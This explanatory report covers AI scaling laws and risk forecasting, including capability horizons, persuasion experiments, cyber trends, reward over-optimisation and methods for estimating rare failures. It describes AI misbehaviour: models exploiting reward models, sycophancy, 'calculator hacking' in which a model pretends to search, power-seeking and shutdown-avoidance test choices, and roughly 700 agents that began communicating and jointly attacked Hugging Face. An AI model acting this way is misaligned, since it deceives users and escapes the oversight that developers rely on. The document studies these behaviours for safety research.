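According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Extending that trend from GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives about 166 points for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The trend was published in advance and predicted this score well, although this test covers less than a year of new models.

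The index also agrees with METR's results. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has measured, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures rely on self-contained tasks with easily checked answers.

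Whether progress appears to have accelerated depends partly on the curve one fits. Epoch AI compared seven curves, including a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a quadratic and an exponential. A fair comparison must penalise the more flexible curves for their extra constants. Curves that fit past data almost equally well can still give very different forecasts, because a quadratic or an exponential keeps getting steeper.

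### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Developers now use the slope of such an index to test whether AI is accelerating AI research. They compare the slope before and after a certain date. If the index rose by 8 points a year before that date and 16 points a year after it, the rate of progress would have doubled. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it reaches that threshold. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.)

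Early evidence on the question was thin. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted the conclusion because of later tests.

Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering the other evidence, METR said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

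The estimate depends on the newest models. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 by adding models that were still unreleased. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could instead be read as showing a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Choosing the date of the break after seeing the data also tends to exaggerate the change.

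The choice of baseline also matters. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the normal rate were 25% higher than the one METR used, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

A steeper slope alone isn't enough to tell us what caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions. Naam believes that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Spending also pays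 for staff and experiments, so their finding could be right even if METR is right about training compute.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

### Do the trends match work inside AI companies?

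*Research acceleration* estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete the company's own research tasks by themselves, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The first two rows of the table give its figures. The last two are rough calculations that draw METR's curve through the two percentages for each month and treat the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
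|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little more slowly than METR's. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because success rose so much on the longest tasks that the curve became flatter. These 80% values are very uncertain because they lie far outside the task lengths in the two groups. But Naam similarly finds from OpenAI's more detailed data that the company's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. So although the 80% horizon kept pace with the 50% horizon on METR's tasks, it may not do so on real research.

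Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and a company's own researchers know their code and work faster than METR's contractors. Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of up to 10, which would still leave a gap of 3 to 4 times.

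Success also varied widely with the kind of work, so a single time horizon for "AI research" doesn't show how agents do on each kind. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

METR has tried to avoid measuring human hours by comparing costs instead. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%. The trial covered one task and six models, which is too little data to project a trend yet.

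### How good have the forecasts been?

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

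Extending a trend has sometimes been too cautious as well. Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days, applied to o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025, gives a horizon of about 10 hours for September 2026. Another group measured horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it forecast that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour.

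Forecasts of rapid acceleration have a mixed record. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. It later found that progress in 2025, on the measures it could quantify, had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Naam calculates that the horizons in the original scenario are now more than 100 times those on real research tasks. By contrast, Mowshowitz considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). His change of mind shows how seriously he takes METR's report, but it adds no new evidence.

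The case for extrapolation is that the horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, through several changes in how developers train models, and that people who expected a slowdown on benchmarks have mostly been wrong. METR also says it has seen no sign of growth levelling off. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential too, so the lack of a slowdown so far doesn't show how long the growth will last. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". A slowdown in spending on compute could cause this, unless better algorithms or AI's own contribution to research made up for it.

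The next test of the trend is close. On Kwa and colleagues' original trend, a model would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a model will reach that horizon around April 2027.

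## Do harmful capabilities and behaviours grow predictably?

The trends in the last section mostly measure useful work, but researchers also look for laws and trends in harmful abilities and behaviour. This requires separating what a model can do from what it tends to do. The ability to win a political argument matters when somebody chooses to use it, while a tendency to flatter users who are wrong can affect people who never asked for flattery.

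### Does persuasion depend on model size?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. In an experiment with 25,982 adults, each person read one message from a model, one from a human, or none, and then rated their agreement with the policy. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement from the group that read nothing. In percentage points, the team's fit gives

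effect = 5.77 + 1.26·ln(N/37.9 billion),

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times the parameters add 1.26 × ln 10, or 2.9 points, and each further point takes 2.2 times as many parameters.

The team concluded that persuasion by single messages would soon reach a ceiling. They based this not on the formula, which keeps rising by 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, but on an analysis, not planned in advance, of whether the messages were coherent, on topic and on the right side of the issue. Once they adjusted for this, size no longer had a significant effect, and the best models already had perfect scores. A direct comparison also suggests that the curve flattens. Under the formula, a model with 300 billion parameters, the size the team assumed for Claude 3 Opus, should beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points, but Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. The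 2025 journal version dropped the mention of a scaling law from its title, which became *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) then studied conversations. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The table shows how much different changes added to the persuasive effect.

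| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, models with identical post-training | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

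Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in post-training, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.19 points that the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the effect of a tenfold increase in compute was only 0.32 points (confidence interval −1.18 to 1.85). GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, although outsiders believe both are considerably larger.

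An 8-billion-parameter Llama model shifted users' opinions by about 6 points, and by about 9 when a reward model chose the replies it predicted would be most persuasive. That made it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much compute to train. A rule that applies only to models above a compute threshold would therefore not cover some of the most persuasive systems.

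The gains came with a loss of accuracy. The Decoder reported that GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when the prompt asked for information, compared with 78% under other prompts.

### Did the early law predict that AI would beat experts?

In 2024, no model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people who could win up to £1,000. In its four experiments, AI and human persuaders had 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the persuaders tried to change political attitudes, and AI was more persuasive than every group of humans.

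| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

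The 2024 law would not have predicted these results, although it may still be right about single messages. The 2025 experiments imply effects of about 7.2 points for a single message by GPT-4o and 6.9 for one by GPT-4.5, so there was no sign of a gain from scale. But conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message, and the prompt for facts and evidence added 27%. Increasing 7 points by both percentages gives 12.5 to 13.5, close to the average of 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments of 2026. This calculation combines different issues and participants, and it uses results nobody had in 2024. Still, it suggests that the way people used the models can account for most of the increase, even with no gain from model size.

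The 2026 experiments also suggest that the number of checkable claims in a conversation is a better input for a scaling law than the number of parameters. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across 13 groups of conversations, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

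But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the debaters tied with the slowed-down AI while making fewer than five claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a scaling law based on the number of claims could not be used to tell whether people were being informed or misled.

Most of the effect faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to a paid study with long conversations (typically 14 minutes in the first experiment), and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from voters. The influence of such systems therefore depends on how often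 people talk to them as well as how persuasive each conversation is.

### What does the cyber trend say about extrapolating a risk?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks hacking ability with time horizons like METR's. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the method, in which models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained test systems. AISI reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

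In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and 34-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

When AISI left out one model at a time, its February estimate of the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. The estimate therefore did not depend heavily on any one model, but this check does not show how far the next models might depart from the trend. AISI cautions that its curve is not a prediction or a fixed law.

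AISI also can't tell whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, as with Anthropic's models in the last section. Later models would normally settle this, but the test has few tasks left that are hard enough for them. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Few people have attempted these six tasks, so the estimates of how long they take are uncertain too.

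The measured horizon depends on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without this limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A real attacker could use more tokens. In larger simulations of attacks on company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulations, in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other. AISI's earlier published results came from an older version of the same model, so even a forecast tied to the release of new models could have come too late.

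Both trends underestimated the next models, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Two errors are too few to show that such forecasts always underestimate progress, but anyone planning defences around a projected date should allow for an earlier one. The doubling time also doesn't measure growth in damage, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and AISI says it does not know how these abilities carry over to defended systems.

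### How far can training push a flawed reward?

Many tendencies come from the way developers train models to please people. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, the language model can learn to get high scores with answers that people don't like. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

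Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a formula for overoptimisation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the "true" reward. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and measured how the true reward changed.

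They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward is

R = d(α − βd)

when the reward model picks the best of n answers, and

R = d(α − β·ln d)

for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β come from the fit. The α term is the initial benefit and the β term is the growing cost of exploiting errors in the reward model.

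Setting the derivative to zero gives the d at which the true reward peaks and optimisation should stop. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. The divergence is then 2.5² = 6.25. Since the divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, this means choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 lowers the true reward to 1.16, even though the small reward model gives the chosen answers higher scores.

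Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. Such forecasts are rare for laws about undesirable behaviour. Although n increased 60-fold, d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was smaller than it appears. The formula's constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the team could predict the highest true reward for each size.

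The larger language model exploited the reward model about as much as the smaller one. When the researchers used a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between true and predicted reward hardly changed. They compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

Similar curves appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. But a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula, so these data don't identify the exact equation.

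Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The developer is in effect choosing the best of many options with random values, and the expected value of the best one grows very slowly with the number of options. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles ln M, which raises the possible gain by 41%. The formula also implies that K should grow in line with ln M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

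The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A large model again judged the answers in place of humans. Both laws therefore describe how well a small reward model approximates a larger one, and the constants could be quite different for real people, whose preferences are less consistent.

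### Are the errors of larger models systematic or random?

A model that pursues the wrong goal consistently poses a different danger from one that fails at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the error also contains variance. The team split the total as

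error = bias² + variance

and called the share due to variance "error-incoherence". The tests included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety.

Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But among attempts at the same question, variance also made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

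The effect of size was less regular. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the incoherent share of errors stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. In an artificial task where small networks learned to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

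The share of error due to variance can rise even when random failures do not increase. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger model has 0.05 of each. Incoherence, which is variance divided by total error, rises from 25% to 50%, although the variance has halved.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence supports this only where the training goal is right. They acknowledge that their tasks had no meaningful error in the goal, and that bias could dominate if the goal were badly specified. Gao and colleagues studied badly specified goals and found that more optimisation made the results worse in a predictable way. Variance and bias also need different remedies, since averaging the answers from E attempts divides the variance by E but leaves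 the bias unchanged. Averaging is often impossible for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

### Is there a scaling law for safety?

If scores on safety tests rise smoothly with compute, a developer might claim that larger models are safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 chat models by capability and compared that ranking with their rankings on safety tests. Each model's capability score was the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. The paper also compared the safety rankings with training compute, for models whose compute it could estimate. In the table, a positive rank correlation means that more capable models tend to be safer.

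| Safety test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral norms) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench (answers that people prefer) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI (ethical choices in text games) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 | −0.67 |
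| Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety tests correlated strongly with general capability. With only 26 models, correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4 could be due to chance, so the jailbreak results show no clear trend.

The ETHICS benchmark tests a model's moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI tests its behaviour. More capable models did better on ETHICS and somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may mostly measure capability, but they warn against assuming this of any particular test without checking.

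The result for flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, fits the finding in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −0.66, in base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants, so that training can't be the only cause. But a correlation between rankings doesn't show how much flattery ten times the compute would add, so it is not enough to forecast the next model's behaviour. It also describes common behaviour in models from 2024 or earlier. Predicting rare failures, which the next section covers, requires other methods.

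Of the items in the table, hazardous knowledge has the strongest link to compute. This is unsurprising, since a model that learns more biology will usually also learn the dangerous parts. The test measures what a model knows, and a later section looks at a trial of whether such knowledge helps people in a laboratory.

These results make a single scaling law for safety hard to defend. A curve of TruthfulQA scores against compute might extrapolate well, but it would largely reflect capability. An average over all the tests in the table could rise, fall or stay level as models grow, depending on how the tests are weighted. To show progress in safety itself, a law would have to compare models of equal capability or use a test that capability alone does not improve.

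Even for a single property, the result can depend on the measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues found that calibration on MMLU had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy when they measured it by the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they directly measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration, so a developer who used it to compare models could mistake higher accuracy for better calibration.

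## How do rare failures add up across millions of uses?

A failure too rare to appear in a safety test can still happen thousands of times once a model is in wide use. Suppose a developer runs n = 10,000 test queries and sees no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures.

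In general, the bound after n tests without a failure is 3/n. A developer would need three billion tests without a failure to show by testing alone that a billion queries would produce at most one failure on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people already send language models billions of queries a day.

### Replaying real conversations

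Developers can estimate the rate of more common failures before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. An automatic grader then counts the bad answers. Across several GPT-5 models, the median forecast of the failure rate was off by a factor of 1.5.

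In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the behaviours a developer most needs to know about.

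The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. At those rates, a billion answers would include 352,000 cases instead of the forecast 17,000.

OpenAI says the method can't measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Estimating the rates of rarer failures therefore requires extrapolation. A failure just below that limit could still happen almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

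### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from tests in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A model's answer to the same query varies between attempts, so every query has some probability of producing the bad output, even if the first answer is harmless. They call this the elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

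1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query. Researchers can sample many answers, or more cheaply, calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S(ψ), the share of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = b − aψ.
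4. Extend the line. The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that a share 1/n of all queries exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = (ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−e^(−ψ)) turns this back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three patterns after rescaling. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the maximum exceeds x is

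1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ and β are constants. When x is large, the inner term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε, the whole expression is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β). Its logarithm is −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x.

The theory allows ψ to follow any of the three patterns. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern by analogy with pretraining, where loss roughly follows a power law in compute. They suggest that picking the worst of more and more queries is a similar kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the formula, but the evidence for it has to come from measurements.

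In an invented example, the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 1 in 10,000, and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. With one answer per query, the test would almost certainly find no failure. For simplicity, the line here runs through these two points instead of being fitted to ten points, which gives a = 5.68 and b = −19.5.

| Number of queries | Score ψ of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
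|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score. The chance that at least one answer is harmful is higher than the risk from the worst query alone, because many other queries each add a little. For 100,000 queries, adding up the probabilities along the line gives a chance of about 10%, compared with 1.7% for the worst query.

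The forecast is sensitive to the few data points it is based on. If the highest probability in the test had been 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would have been 6.1%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each question, and the team used a small sample of them to forecast the results for a much larger sample. In a second experiment, they gave a model different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek power or avoid being shut down.

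The table shows typical errors as factors, so 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |
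| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,600 |

The bell curve's large errors show that typical queries are a poor guide to extreme ones. The tail method is far more accurate, but its errors vary widely. About 72% of its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of 10. If the typical error of 47 covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 2,500. The tail method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it erred on the side of caution more often.

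Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. When the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5. This is encouraging, but the test covered at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were high enough that the forecasts had less room to be off by a large factor.

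In all these experiments, the larger sample had at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation. The researchers believe the line would still predict accurately, since this is only a few more steps on a logarithmic scale, but they had no data to check this.

When failures are rare, estimating their rate by sampling whole answers takes many samples. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.004% of the time, the answer counts as 0.0002 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities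 of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers could not use it on a commercial model.

### Do users ask what testers ask?

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but even small differences between the two can matter when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording most likely to produce one. Testing only the original could therefore have underestimated the risk for a user with slightly different phrasing by a factor of about 200,000.

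Common failures are less sensitive to changes in what users ask. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to separate the effect of changing queries from faults in their simulation. They found that a perfect simulation would have reduced their largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Even public conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave forecasts with an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. But the study covered successive models in one product, and a much more capable new model may attract quite different requests.

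The tail may also change shape beyond the test data. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, so its ten highest scores would probably not reflect the trick. A million queries would contain about 20, and about ten of those would cause failures.

The probability of a rare failure can also be estimated in stages, without assuming the shape of the distribution's tail. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe results and create variations whose results are at least as severe. They repeat this until they reach the behaviour of interest, then multiply the shares of prompts that passed each stage. If three stages each keep 10% of prompts and 20% of the last group show the behaviour, its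 probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The team used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, but the estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

Users also adapt by repeating and sharing queries that work. In the example above, the worst of 100,000 queries has a 1.7% chance of working, but someone who sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If that person shares the query online, it becomes common, even though the forecast treats it as a 1-in-100,000 event. Jones and colleagues modelled only attackers who do not adapt, so their forecasts do not cover this.

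### When failures are not independent

Forecasts of this kind usually multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the events are independent. For instance, Angell and colleagues forecast the worst of n new queries by writing the chance that at least one has an elicitation probability above τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of queries at or below τ. They raise F(τ) to the power n because they assume that each query is drawn independently from the same distribution.

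Failures can share a cause, such as a faulty update, and so happen together. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses on average. If the failures are independent, a million uses have a 63% chance of at least one failure and almost no chance of more than ten. If failures instead come in batches of 1,000, the chance of any failure in a million uses is only 0.1%. The average is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether to prepare for a few failures or for 1,000 at once.

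If n systems each fail with probability p and every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If 1,200 agents each have a 1% chance of misbehaving, the expected number that misbehave is 12. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 3.4, so 30 cases would be extremely unlikely. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, the standard deviation rises to 38. Correlation also weakens the evidence from tests. Those 1,200 agents would provide only about as much information about the average rate as ten independent ones, so the 3/n bound from the start of this section would be far too low.

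When agents communicate, one agent's misbehaviour can cause others to misbehave, so their failures become correlated. Suppose each agent that misbehaves leads R others to do the same, on average. One initial case then produces 1 + R + R² + … cases in total, which is 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1. With R = 0.5 the total is 2, and with R = 0.9 it is 10. If R is above 1, the misbehaviour can spread until few unaffected agents remain. A developer who tests agents one at a time can measure how often initial cases occur, but not R.

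According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, after agents that should have been isolated began communicating. In an estimate of the failure rate, an event like this counts as closer to one failure than to 700.

### What can monitoring correct after release?

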